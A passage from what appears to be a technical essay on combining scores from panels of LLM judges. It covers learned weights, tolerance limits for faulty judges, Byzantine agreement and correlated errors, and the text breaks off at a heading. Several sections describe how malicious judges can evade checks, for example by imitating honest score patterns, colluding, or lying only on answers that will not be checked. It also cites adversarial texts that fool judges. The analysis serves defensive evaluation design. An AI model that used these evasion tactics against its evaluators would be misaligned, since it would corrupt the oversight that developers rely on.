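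*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) compared these options on 2,000 answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. Ten judges each scored one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. The ratings to predict came from a language model, which played one of 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, chosen at random for each answer. The researchers measured R², the share of the variation in the ratings that a rule explains.

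| Rule | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Mean of the ten judges, converted to the ratings' scale | 0.498 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| Additive model | 0.575 |
| Small neural network | 0.578 |

The regression in this comparison had only the judges' mean as its input, so it could stretch and shift the mean but could not favour one judge over another. More than half of the improvement over the plain mean therefore came from correcting the scale. That correction helps predict a rating but does not change which of two answers scores higher. The near tie between the neural network and the additive model suggests that interactions between judges mattered little.

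Sprejer and colleagues then imitated faulty judges by distorting the scores in five ways: they made judges too harsh, too generous or too reluctant to give extreme scores, or shifted their scores up or down. The mean lost up to 40% of its R², while the fitted rules stayed fairly stable, especially the additive model. The researchers do not state whether they refitted the rules after distorting the scores, and the meaning of the result depends on this. They attribute the stability to corrections that the rules learn "during training", which suggests that the training data included distorted scores.

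If judge *j*'s scores rise by *b* points after the developer fits a linear rule, the rule's output is off by *wⱼb*, just as a mean of *n* judges would be off by *b*/*n*. Refitting the rule lowers its constant by *wⱼb* and removes the error. A refitted additive model can undo any distortion that keeps different scores distinct and in the same order. Linear regression was also stable in the experiment, which is hard to explain without refitting. The experiment is therefore probably evidence that refitting on fresh labels can repair a fault, but it does not show that a rule already in use would withstand one.

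In a post about an earlier version of the project, co-author Faustino writes that any change to the set of judges requires retraining. He lists a test with a badly instructed judge as future work. He expects that a rule trained on such a judge could learn to treat its high scores as low ones.

A fitted rule's accuracy also depends on the raters whose scores it is fitted to. When Sprejer and colleagues replaced half of the simulated raters with ones who scored up to two points too high or too low, or who avoided the ends of the scale, R² fell below 0.40. The plain mean isn't fitted to ratings, so its R² would have stayed at 0.498. Random errors did less harm, and R² was still above 0.50 when they affected 30% of the raters.

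Even a rule learned from accurate ratings can give too little weight to a judge that matters. Sprejer and colleagues call it concerning that the harmlessness judge had almost no influence on the additive model's result. If few training answers are dangerous, the harmlessness score rarely helps to predict a rating, so the fitted rule gives it little weight. The rule may then give a dangerous answer a high score despite that judge's objection, which should have been decisive.

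### When one judge outweighs the rest

Suppose three independent judges are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time. If their votes are weighted by the log-odds of their accuracy, the weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85. The first weight exceeds the sum of the other two, so the first judge decides every case. The weighted panel is therefore right 90% of the time, compared with 86.8% for a majority vote. If an update makes the first judge wrong every time and the weights stay the same, the weighted panel is always wrong too, while a majority vote is right when both other judges are, or 49% of the time.

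Learning the weights therefore scores 3.2 points higher than equal votes while the first judge works and 49 points lower when it fails. Equal votes are the better choice if the chance of such a failure is above 0.032/(0.032 + 0.49), or about 6%.

This result follows from the size of the panel. *Performance evaluation of some special classes of weighted majority rules* identifies the voting rules that can be optimal in groups of fewer than six. With three members who are all better than chance, the only two are a simple majority and letting the best member decide. If no weight exceeds the sum of the other two, any two judges outvote the third, whatever the exact weights are. With two judges at 70%, the third should decide alone only if its accuracy is above 84.5%. A hundred checks per judge are often too few to establish which of the two rules is better for a panel. In the example, random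 variation in the checks would make the first weight look smaller than the sum of the other two about one time in eight.

A simple limit prevents one judge from taking over. Let *W* be the sum of all the weights, none of them negative. If judge *j* is wrong and all the others are right, the correct verdict has a weight of *W* − *wⱼ* behind it and the wrong one has *wⱼ*. The correct verdict wins when

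$$W - w_j > w_j, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad w_j < \frac{W}{2}$$

So each judge's weight must stay below half the total. When judges give scores, the same limit prevents one bad judge from pushing the weighted median, the score with half of the total weight on either side, outside the range of the honest scores. But when the other judges are divided, a judge below the limit can still decide the case if its weight exceeds the difference in weight between the two sides.

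In a panel of three, the limit brings the panel back to majority voting and loses all the gain from weighting. Larger panels can keep the gain. Suppose five judges have accuracies of 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60%. Each of the two best then has 39% of the total weight.

| Panel | Rule | Correct if all judges work | Correct if one of the best is always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 70%, 70% | Log-odds weights | 90.0% | 0% |
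| 90%, 70%, 70% | Equal votes | 86.8% | 49.0% |
| 90%, 90%, 60%, 60%, 60% | Log-odds weights | 92.7% | 58.3% |
| 90%, 90%, 60%, 60%, 60% | Equal votes | 87.7% | 60.5% |

In the larger panel, the weights gain 5.0 points when all the judges work and lose only 2.2 when one of the best fails, so they are worth using unless the chance of that failure is above 70%.

Negative weights carry a different risk. If a developer reverses the votes of a judge that is right 30% of the time, and the vendor later fixes the judge so that it is right 70% of the time, the reversed votes will be wrong 70% of the time. A weight of zero would discard the judge's information but avoid this risk.

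### Whether checks would find the fault first

A developer who learns the weights could try to detect a fault before it does damage by regularly comparing each judge with trusted labels. This works well for large, constant faults. If a judge whose ordinary errors are typically 1.5 points becomes two points stricter, its average error over twenty checks is about six times the random variation in that average. Occasional faults are much harder to find. If a share *r* of answers has the fault, the chance that *m* random checks include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵐ.

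| Share of answers affected | Chance that 300 checks include one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | about 30,000 |

A developer may also check an affected answer without recognising the fault. Suppose an honest judge is wrong on 10% of answers. In 300 checks it makes about 30 mistakes, give or take five, so a fault that adds three more is too small to notice in the total. A developer needs about 5,700 checks to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 10% to 11%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Unlike a plausible wrong verdict, a score of zero for an excellent answer stands out by itself.

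Random checks offer the least protection against a malicious judge that falsifies only the decisive scores, so it is more useful to check answers that settle a ranking or barely pass a threshold. The results of these checks also become outdated when the model changes. In Sunkavalli's essay study, scores dropped between two versions of Claude Sonnet, so any correction fitted to the older version would have been wrong for the newer one.

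### An experiment that could settle the choice

Learned weights have a clear advantage over fixed rules when a fault was present during fitting and stays the same afterwards. Testing faults that begin later would require a small change to Sprejer and colleagues' experiment. The researchers would fit the learned rules on clean scores, freeze them, distort one judge's scores on new answers, and compare the results with those from the mean, the median and weights below the limit. They could then refit the learned rules with 50, 100 or 300 fresh labels to see how many the rules need to recover.

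The other missing figure is how often judges change after a developer has fitted the weights. A 6% chance of complete failure was enough to favour equal votes in the three-judge example, but the five-judge example required a 70% chance. A developer who runs a fixed copy of an open model can rule out silent updates, so learned weights are safer there than with a hosted model that the vendor may change at any time.

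## How many bad judges a panel can tolerate

Most of the examples so far had one bad judge. Adding more eventually defeats every combining rule, and if a developer has only the scores, this happens once half the judges are bad. A vote can become less accurate than a single honest judge well before that.

### The limit of one half

Suppose six judges compare models A and B on a thousand questions. Judges 1, 2 and 3 score A's answers higher, and judges 4, 5 and 6 score B's higher. Two situations fit these scores equally well:

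- A is better. Judges 1 to 3 are honest, and judges 4 to 6 give the scores that honest judges would give if B were better.
- B is better. Judges 4 to 6 are honest, and judges 1 to 3 give the scores that honest judges would give if A were better.

A rule that uses only the scores returns the same verdict in both situations, so it is wrong in one of them. A longer test does not help, because the bad judges can keep up the imitation, including plausible random errors, for any number of questions. Knowing which judge gave which score does not help either, because that is also the same in both situations. If more than half the judges are bad, the extra ones can give the same scores in both situations, so the argument still holds.

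A panel can tolerate one bad judge out of three, two out of five or three out of seven. Adding a fourth judge to a panel of three does not raise the limit, because two bad judges would be half the panel.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) describes an easy way for bad raters to imitate honest ones. They copy the honest ratings but shuffle which items the ratings belong to. Their ratings then have the same mix of high and low values as the honest ones and agree with one another just as well.

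The argument does not apply to faults that look nothing like honest judging. If a parser error makes four of seven judges score every answer zero, the developer can recognise those judges and drop them, even though they are the majority.

### Protection in one direction costs protection in the other

The minimum seems to break this limit, since it withstands four overrating judges out of five. It can do so only because it has no protection against scores that are too low. Suppose a rule could withstand *u* judges that score too high and also *d* judges that score too low, where *u* + *d* = *n*. Let *d* judges give an answer a 2 and the other *u* judges give it a 9. Either the answer deserves a 2 and *u* judges overrated it, or it deserves a 9 and *d* judges underrated it. The rule would have to return 2 in one case and 9 in the other from identical scores, which is impossible. So every rule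 must satisfy

$$u + d \le n - 1$$

If a rule protects equally in both directions, this is the limit of one half again.

The table shows how many bad judges each rule can withstand, meaning that they cannot push the result outside the range of the honest judges' scores. For votes, this means they cannot overturn a unanimous verdict of the honest judges.

| Combining rule | Overrating judges withstood | Underrating judges withstood | In a panel of five |
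|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Trimmed mean, *g* scores dropped at each end | *g* | *g* | 1 and 1 if *g* = 1 |
| Median or majority vote (odd *n*) | (*n* − 1)/2 | (*n* − 1)/2 | 2 and 2 |
| Second-lowest score, or rejection after two objections | *n* − 2 | 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Lowest score, or a veto for every judge | *n* − 1 | 0 | 4 and 0 |
| Weighted median or weighted vote | Any group with less than half the weight | Any group with less than half the weight | 1 and 1 for weights of 39%, 39% and three of 7% |

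The median, the second-lowest score and the lowest score all reach the maximum total of *n* − 1. The mean is less fragile than its zeros suggest, because a bad judge can shift a mean of clipped scores by only a fraction of the scale.

The table leaves out the geometric median because its guarantee, described earlier, only limits the size of the error and becomes loose as the share of bad judges nears one half. In an experiment from *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025), eight honest judges scored ten answers to a question on five criteria. Added bad judges gave full marks to one answer from a sabotaged model and zeros to the rest. The geometric median still picked a good answer with six bad judges but picked the sabotaged one with seven, although they were less than half of the panel.

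Seven bad judges out of fifteen are a minority, though Jo and Park treat seven as beyond the method's tolerance. The method probably failed because the honest judges' scores differed. The seven bad judges' identical lists of scores all pull the estimate towards the same point, while the eight honest lists pull in slightly different directions. If the honest lists' combined pull is weaker than that of the seven bad ones, the geometric median lands exactly on the bad judges' list. By the formula for *C* given earlier, the error can be up to 1.5 times the honest judges' largest error with six bad judges out of fourteen, and 2.1 times with seven out of fifteen. The ordinary median of the judges' total scores would have chosen correctly, giving the best answer 66 out of 100 and the sabotaged one 39.

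### Why a vote can fail despite an honest majority

An honest majority guarantees a correct vote only if honest judges never make mistakes. Suppose each honest judge is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and each bad judge is always wrong. In a panel of three with one bad judge, both honest judges have to be right, which happens 0.8² = 64% of the time. In a panel of five with one bad judge, at least three of the four honest judges have to be right:

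$$4 \times 0.8^3 \times 0.2 + 0.8^4 = 81.9\%$$

| Judges | No bad judge | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 0% | – | – |
| 3 | 89.6% | 64.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 81.9% | 51.2% | 0% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 90.1% | 73.7% | 41.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 94.4% | 85.2% | 65.5% |

A panel of three with one bad judge is thus worse than one honest judge, even though its share of bad judges is below the limit of one half. A panel with an odd number of judges needs five members to beat one honest judge if one member is bad, nine if two are bad and thirteen if three are bad.

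With one bad judge out of three, the vote is still safer than a single judge, because the developer doesn't know which judges are honest. A judge picked at random is right only 53.3% of the time, compared with 64% for the vote. With three bad judges out of seven, however, the random pick does better, at 45.7% compared with 41.0% for the vote.

In a very large panel, chance variation in the votes becomes negligible. If a share *a* of the judges is always wrong and the rest are right with probability *p*, then close to (1 − *a*)*p* of all the votes are correct. The majority is right if this share exceeds one half, which means

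$$a < 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

| Accuracy of honest judges | Largest tolerable share of bad judges |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 44.4% |
| 80% | 37.5% |
| 70% | 28.6% |
| 60% | 16.7% |

Above this limit, adding judges makes the verdict worse. If honest judges are right 60% of the time and a fifth of the panel is bad, a panel of five is right 48% of the time, a panel of 25 about 42% and a panel of 505 about 15%. Errors that the honest judges share make the vote even less reliable.

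A judge that is always wrong has to know the right answer, which honest judges often do not. If the bad judges are right with probability *b*, where *b* is less than *p*, the limit becomes

$$a < \frac{p - \tfrac12}{p - b}$$

For judges that vote at random, *b* is ½ and the limit is 100%, so a large enough panel can outvote any smaller proportion of them. In a small panel, a random voter still lowers accuracy. A panel of five with one such judge is right 89.6% of the time, the same as a panel of three honest judges, so the random voter adds nothing and also cancels the benefit of one honest judge.

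A malicious judge that knows no more than the honest ones does the most damage by voting against its own honest verdict. Then *b* is 1 − *p*, and the limit is again one half, whatever *p* is. The lower limits in the table apply to an attacker with inside knowledge, such as one who planted the error in the answer the panel is judging.

A developer can also check whether bad judges could have decided a particular vote. If at most *f* judges are bad and one verdict leads by more than *f* votes, that verdict also leads among the honest judges, because it would still be ahead after losing *f* votes. In a panel of five, a 4 to 1 result passes this check for up to two bad judges, while a 3 to 2 result fails even for one. If a vote passes, the bad judges did not decide it, but the honest majority may still be wrong.

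### Why the limit falls to one third without a trusted combiner

All these limits assume that one trusted program collects the scores and applies the rule. If organisations that do not trust one another each run a judge, each may have to collect the scores and compute the verdict itself. A bad judge can then send different scores to different organisations. Suppose the pass mark is 6, and the honest judges run by organisations A and B give a 4 and an 8. A bad third judge sends a 3 to A and a 9 to B. A computes a median of 4 and fails the answer, while B computes a median of 8 and passes it.

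In 1982, Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that participants exchanging unsigned messages can guarantee two conditions only if more than two thirds of them are honest. All honest participants must use the same value for each sender, and if the sender is honest, that value must be the one it sent.

Three participants cannot meet both requirements if one is bad. Suppose C tells A "pass", but B tells A that C said "fail". If C is honest and B is lying, A must use "pass". But C may instead have told A "pass" and B "fail", so that B's report is true. A receives the same messages in both cases, so it must use "pass" in both. By the same reasoning, B must use "fail" because it heard "fail" directly from C. A and B therefore end up with different values if C is the liar.

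The same problem affects larger groups. If some method let 3*m* participants cope with *m* bad ones, three participants could each simulate a third of the group and so cope with one bad participant, which is impossible. A group therefore needs at least 3*m* + 1 participants to cope with *m* bad ones, which means four for one bad participant, seven for two and ten for three. The minimum is the same even if the participants only need to reach approximately equal values.

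Four participants can tolerate one bad one if each receiver passes on what it heard from the sender and then takes the median of its three values. If the sender is honest, each honest receiver has at least two correct copies out of three. If the sender is bad, all three receivers are honest and hold the same three values, so they compute the same median.

Unforgeable signatures remove the one-third limit if messages arrive within a known time. When C signs both a "pass" and a "fail", A and B can exchange the signed messages and see that C is lying. Lamport and colleagues prove that honest participants can then agree on what was sent, no matter how many participants are bad. But agreeing on the scores does not make them correct, so a panel that takes their median still needs an honest majority.

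If messages can be delayed for an unknown time, a panel of *n* judges can tolerate *f* bad ones only if *n* is greater than 3*f*, even with signatures. Since the bad judges may never reply, the others cannot wait for more than *n* − *f* replies. Up to *f* of those replies may still come from bad judges, because the missing ones may be from honest judges with slow connections. That leaves at least *n* − 2*f* honest replies, which are certain to outnumber the bad ones only if *n* is greater than 3*f*.

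### Agreement protocols for judging models

Recent work applies these ideas to language models. In Jo and Park's system, judges exchange signed scores over a network with a known maximum delay, and each computes the geometric median itself, so the system is designed to tolerate nearly half of the judges being faulty. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, allow for unknown delays and therefore require at least 3*f* + 1 agents. A verdict on a claim becomes final only after at least 2*f* + 1 of them sign it.

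Xu and colleagues found that two bad agents out of ten could defeat their own protocol. The eight honest agents voted 5 to 3 that the evidence for a claim was insufficient, but both bad agents voted that it supported the claim. The published tie-breaking order resolved the resulting 5–5 tie as "support", so the protocol certified the honest minority's verdict. Requiring a lead of at least one vote prevented this attack and reduced the share of rounds that reached a verdict by at most two percentage points. A one-vote lead still doesn't rule out interference, because two bad agents can turn an honest 5–4 majority into a 5–6 loss.

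Lamport and colleagues argued that a few traitors can change a decision only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither option can be called bad. This may be true of battle plans, but it is not true of a panel that checks facts. If four judges find a proof valid and three find an error in it, one side is wrong.

Other systems make it harder for a bad judge to adapt its scores. *InfiCoEvalChain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has evaluators run benchmarks on their own computers and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their result, then reveal the result itself only after everyone has committed to one. This prevents a malicious evaluator from waiting to see the other scores and then choosing the most damaging one that looks normal. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) uses the same technique to make language-model judges commit to their scores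 before they learn which model wrote an answer. The technique does not correct a score that was wrong from the start.

Yang and colleagues also reward evaluators more the closer their scores are to the median. This encourages honesty only while most evaluators are honest, because a dishonest majority would set the median and collect the rewards.

In *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) tried four kinds of attack on a network of small scoring models. Robust rules for combining scores, such as the median, stayed closer to the reference scores than the mean did. They also tested weights that change with each judge's distance from the combined score. On their ten-point scale, a judge loses weight only if it is more than five points away, so a judge that is always four points too low keeps gaining weight. Honest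 judges gain faster, but every weight has the same upper limit, so the bad judge's weight eventually equals theirs.

### How trusted labels help when most judges are bad

The proof of the one-half limit relies on two situations that look identical to the developer. Trusted labels can tell them apart, because they show which group of judges is right. Steinhardt and colleagues use this to find the best items in a large collection when most of the raters are bad. They make few assumptions:

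- A share α of the raters is reliable, and α may be well below one half.
- The reliable raters make independent errors.
- If the developer considers one item much better than another, the reliable raters on average do too, though some may be harsher than others.
- The bad raters may collude and may know exactly how the reliable ones behave.

Reliable raters make up at least a fraction α of all raters and broadly agree on which items are best, so they form a group of at least that size. At most 1/α separate groups can be that large, which means at most three if 30% of the raters are reliable. The developer rates a few randomly chosen items and keeps the group whose choices best fit those ratings.

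In a large collection, two raters may have rated none of the same items, so the algorithm cannot compare them directly. Instead, it estimates each rater's list of top items, under a constraint that favours many raters having the same list. It also gives each list the same maximum length, because otherwise a spammer who gave top ratings to half the items would have more influence than an honest rater who gave them to a tenth. The developer then averages the lists that best match the trusted ratings.

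Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the developer wants the best share β of the items. With a probability of at least 99%, the algorithm finds a set whose average quality is at most ε below that of the true best set. Up to constants that the theorem leaves open, the work required is

$$\text{developer's ratings} \approx \frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\varepsilon)}{\beta\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{ratings per rater} \approx \frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\varepsilon^4}$$

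If there are as many raters as items, the number of ratings needed from the developer and from each rater doesn't grow with the size of the collection. If 40% of the raters are reliable and the developer wants to find the better half of the items with an error of at most 0.1, the formulas give about 780 ratings by the developer and 312,500 by each rater. The developer's number is close to the lowest possible in some cases, and Steinhardt and colleagues think the raters' number can probably be reduced. The guarantee is looser when raters are weak: if reliable raters agree with the developer on a yes-or-no question only 60% of the time, the permitted error is 6ε instead of ε.

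The theorem gives no useful guarantee for a panel of five or seven judges, because it requires at least as many raters as ratings per rater. But on a small panel every judge can score every answer, which makes groups of judges easy to see. Suppose three honest judges and four colluding ones vote on the same answers. The developer labels nine answers chosen at random from those on which the two groups' majorities differ, and trusts the group that is right more often. If the honest group is right on 80% of such answers, the developer will pick it 98% of the time.

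The developer has to wait until the judges have voted before choosing which answers to label. If the bad judges knew the choice in advance, they could vote honestly on those answers and lie on the rest. Steinhardt and colleagues collect their own ratings last for a similar reason. A group that lies on only a few answers is also harder to expose, because most of its disagreements with the honest group come from ordinary errors.

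### Ranking models without any labels

Even without labels, developers may be able to rank models correctly if the judges' faults are consistent enough. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied when this is possible with an unlimited number of scored answers. Their main assumption, constancy, is that a judge makes each kind of error at the same rate for every model it grades.

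With pass-or-fail scores, constancy is almost enough. By Jain and colleagues' formula, a judge that passes a share *a* of good answers and fails a share *r* of bad ones passes this share of a model's answers when a share *g* of them is good:

$$P = (1 - r) + g\,(a + r - 1)$$

If *a* + *r* is greater than 1, a model with more good answers always gets more passes. Suppose a judge passes 97% of good answers (*a* = 0.97) but fails only 25% of bad ones (*r* = 0.25). Models with 95% and 90% good answers then get pass rates of 95.9% and 94.8%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 1.1, but the order is still right. The developer cannot recover *g*, the true share of good answers, without knowing *a* and *r*. If *a* + *r* is less than 1, the order is reversed, and the developer cannot tell this from the pass rates alone.

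Even if a judge treats its own model differently, the ranking can still be recovered with at least two judges and four models, provided constancy holds for all other models.

With three or more score levels, Vossler and colleagues prove that constancy is no longer enough, however many answers the judges score. For example, suppose a judge gives two models these scores on a scale from 1 to 3:

| Model | Answers scored 1, 2 and 3 | True average if the judge is accurate | True average if it gives half of all true 3s a 2 |
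|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 80, 10 | 2.00 | 2.10 |
| B | 35, 35, 30 | 1.95 | 2.25 |

Model A is better if the judge is accurate, but model B is better if the judge gives the top score too rarely and many of B's 2s should be 3s. Both explanations fit the scores perfectly and satisfy constancy.

Adding judges does not remove this ambiguity if the developer looks only at how often each judge gives each score. The Dawid-Skene algorithm also takes into account which judges agree on each answer, but it can fail when judges make the same mistakes.

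Vossler and colleagues instead ask the developer to state in advance which judge errors are plausible and how much they may vary between models. A Bayesian calculation then gives a range of possible ranks for each model, and repeating it with different assumptions shows which parts of the ranking depend on those assumptions. In their tests, this method made the rankings more accurate, and in some cases its ranges contained the true rank about 30% more often than those of existing methods. However, a malicious judge that is harsh to only one model violates the assumption that a judge's errors are constant across models, so the developer needs trusted labels or enough honest judges to detect it.

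## Whether judges fail one at a time or together

In a panel of nine judges, five good ones can outvote four bad ones. But if a single cause makes five judges go wrong at once, the bad judges become the majority. Some researchers therefore argue that developers should worry less about how the verdicts are combined and more about whether the judges err independently.

### Why shared errors survive every combining rule

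No rule for combining scores can remove an error that every judge makes. If all five judges on a panel overlook the same mistake and give an 8 to an answer worth 3, the mean, the median and the minimum are all 8.

Errors that judges only partly share do less harm. Suppose again that each judge's error has variance σ², but that any two errors now have a correlation of *r*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the sum of *n* errors then consists of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *r*σ² each. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the mean:

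$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr]$$

The mean of *m* independent judges has a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of judges, a formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it.

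| Judges | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.39 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.69 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.67 |
| 9 | 3.46 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| No limit | 5.00 | 2.56 | 2.00 |

If each judge is typically 1.5 points off and *r* is 0.39, the mean of nine judges is typically 1.01 points off. Adding any number of similar judges cannot bring that below 0.94.

### Nine judges, seven families, two votes

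The middle column describes a real panel. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple had nine models from seven families answer questions from three inference datasets. Two of them, MNLI and SNLI, ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The third, AlphaNLI, asks which of two explanations fits better. Each dataset supplied 1,000 items that 100 people had labelled, and Kohli took the most common human label as correct. A fourth test used RewardBench, which has pairs of chatbot answers in which the better answer is already known.

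On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which gives an effective number of 2.18 independent judges. Kohli also simulated a panel whose judges kept their own error rates on easy, medium and hard items but erred independently.

| Dataset | Effective number | Best single judge | Panel | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
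| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

Better ways of combining the judges' verdicts recovered little of the shortfall. The best stable method closed 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulation on AlphaNLI. Weights that Kohli calculated from the error correlations closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI. Rewording the instruction barely changed the correlation, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46.

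Choosing judges from different companies reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly, from about 0.44 within a model family to 0.39 between families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kohli concludes that developers need models that reason differently, because adding more models of the same kind cannot replace independent judgement.

Part of this result comes from the questions. People disagreed strongly about most of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. By the same measure, ten human labels carried only as much information as four to six independent ones, because hard items are hard for everyone. But the judges' errors were just as correlated on RewardBench, which has clear-cut answers.

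The choice of judges also matters. On RewardBench pairs, Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.21 among ten open-weight judges, less than half of Kohli's 0.44. Their ten judges gave as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Even at this lower correlation, a developer who counts ten judges' votes on 100 pairs as 1,000 separate observations will calculate too narrow a margin of error. By Kish's formula, it should be about 1.7 times as wide.

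### What one bad judge does to such a panel

Kohli injected no faults, and the judges all worked as intended apart from a few unreadable replies. The study therefore measures how much honest judges' shared errors weaken a panel, not how far one broken judge can move the verdict.

Shared errors can even make a broken judge less harmful. If honest judges make the same errors, their scores lie closer together, and one bad score moves the median less. In the earlier panel of five, four honest judges were typically off by 1.5 points, and the fifth always gave a zero to an answer worth 7. The zero lowers the median by 0.45 points on average if the honest judges' errors are independent, but by only 0.35 if their errors have a correlation of 0.39. The mean falls by 1.40 points in both cases, so the choice of combining rule matters at least as much as before.

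The same happens with votes. Suppose again that honest judges are right 80% of the time and the bad judge is always wrong, but that the honest judges all give the same verdict, right or wrong, on 39% of the answers and vote independently on the rest. The correlation between their errors is then 0.39.

| Panel | Correct with independent errors | Correct with a correlation of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 judges, all honest | 89.6% | 85.9% |
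| 3 judges, one bad | 64.0% | 70.2% |
| 5 judges, all honest | 94.2% | 88.7% |
| 5 judges, one bad | 81.9% | 81.2% |
| 9 judges, all honest | 98.0% | 91.0% |
| 9 judges, one bad | 94.4% | 88.8% |

In the panel of three, the bad judge costs 26 points if the honest judges are independent and 16 if they are correlated.

Acharya and colleagues recommend about three judges, because the effective number hardly grows after that. This is good advice for reducing ordinary error, but a larger panel helps more when one judge is bad. In the table, going from three correlated judges to nine raises accuracy by only 5 points if all are honest and by more than 18 if one is bad. The additional judges bring little new information, but they can still outvote a bad judge if they don't fail at the same time.

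### How often a single judge fails

The best available figures concern unreadable replies. Among the 13 open-weight judges that Acharya and colleagues tested, the average failure rate was 0.59% on HelpSteer 2, zero on UltraFeedback and 3.38% on HelpSteer 3. With 100 answer pairs per judge, the HelpSteer 3 rate amounts to about 44 failures, and the smallest judge, Gemma-4B, produced 33 of them. The other twelve judges averaged a failure rate below 1%. Kohli's study also had few unreadable replies, and 21 of the 28 came from Llama 4 Maverick.

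This pattern fits the idea that faults usually affect one judge, but HelpSteer 3 may be an exception. Acharya and colleagues ran three Claude models on that dataset only, and including them raises the average failure rate to 6.0%, which means the three failed about 17% of the time on average. Three models from one company with such a high failure rate may well share a problem, such as a reply format that the parser does not expect.

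Failure rates alone don't show whether judges fail on the same answers. If three judges each fail on 3.38% of answers and their failures are unrelated, at least two fail together on about 3 answers in 1,000. If every failure has a common cause, they fail together on about 34 in 1,000.

Acharya and colleagues also report that the scores of two judges had an average correlation of 0.49 on both HelpSteer datasets and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. They put these figures into the formula for the effective number, but the formula needs the correlation between errors, and good judges' scores are correlated because they track the same quality. If answer quality varies as much as each judge's errors do, the scores of two judges with unrelated errors have a correlation of 0.5.

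They came closer to measuring whether judges fail together by recording, for each answer, whether a judge's scores fell within a set distance of the reference scores. The correlation between judges on this measure was between 0.45 and 0.53, which makes three judges worth about one and a half independent ones. A developer needs to separate answers that are hard for every judge from faults that several judges share, but this correlation combines the two.

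### Counting sources instead of judges

Developers often build several judges from one base model by giving each a different instruction, for example to check accuracy, safety or style. If an update damages the base model, all of these judges go wrong together. A fault in a base model shared by *k* judges therefore counts as *k* bad judges.

Suppose the sources of a panel supply *k*₁, *k*₂, *k*₃ and so on judges, from the largest number to the smallest. With an odd number of judges *n*, the median or a majority vote withstands the failure of any *s* sources if

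$$k_1 + k_2 + \dots + k_s \le \frac{n-1}{2}$$

| Judges from each source | Bad judges withstood | Failed sources withstood |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 |

The last row is Kohli's panel of nine judges, which includes two models each from OpenAI and Meta. The panel can withstand the failure of any two families, but if OpenAI, Meta and one other family all fail, five of the nine judges are bad.

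If five judges use separate models, and each model has a 1% chance of breaking in a given month, the chance that at least three break in the same month is about 1 in 100,000. If three of the five judges use the same model, that chance is 1 in 100.

A developer can repair the third panel in the table without buying access to another model. If the developer first combines the three related judges' verdicts into one, each source has one verdict, and the median of the three remaining verdicts withstands one failed source. In general, the one-half limit then applies to sources, so a panel with *s* sources can tolerate fewer than *s*/2 failed sources. However, the three related judges together then count no more than either of the other judges.

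Judges can share more than a base model. Acharya and colleagues define a panel as different models that use the same rubric and the same parser. Such a panel may withstand two broken models out of five, but not a broken parser that turns every reply into a zero. For each component, the developer has to work out how many judges would fail if it broke.

Some sources of error that judges share are easy to miss. Zhao and colleagues added ordinary computer programs as judges to a panel of language models. GPT-4o had written the logic of all 30 candidate programs, so the same mistake could have ended up in several of them, even though adding programs looks like a good way to make the judges' errors less alike.

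Texts written to mislead automated judges can also fool several at once, and mixed panels protect against them only partly. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against one weak judge and 19.3% of the time against a panel of seven models.

### Combining rules that allow for dependence

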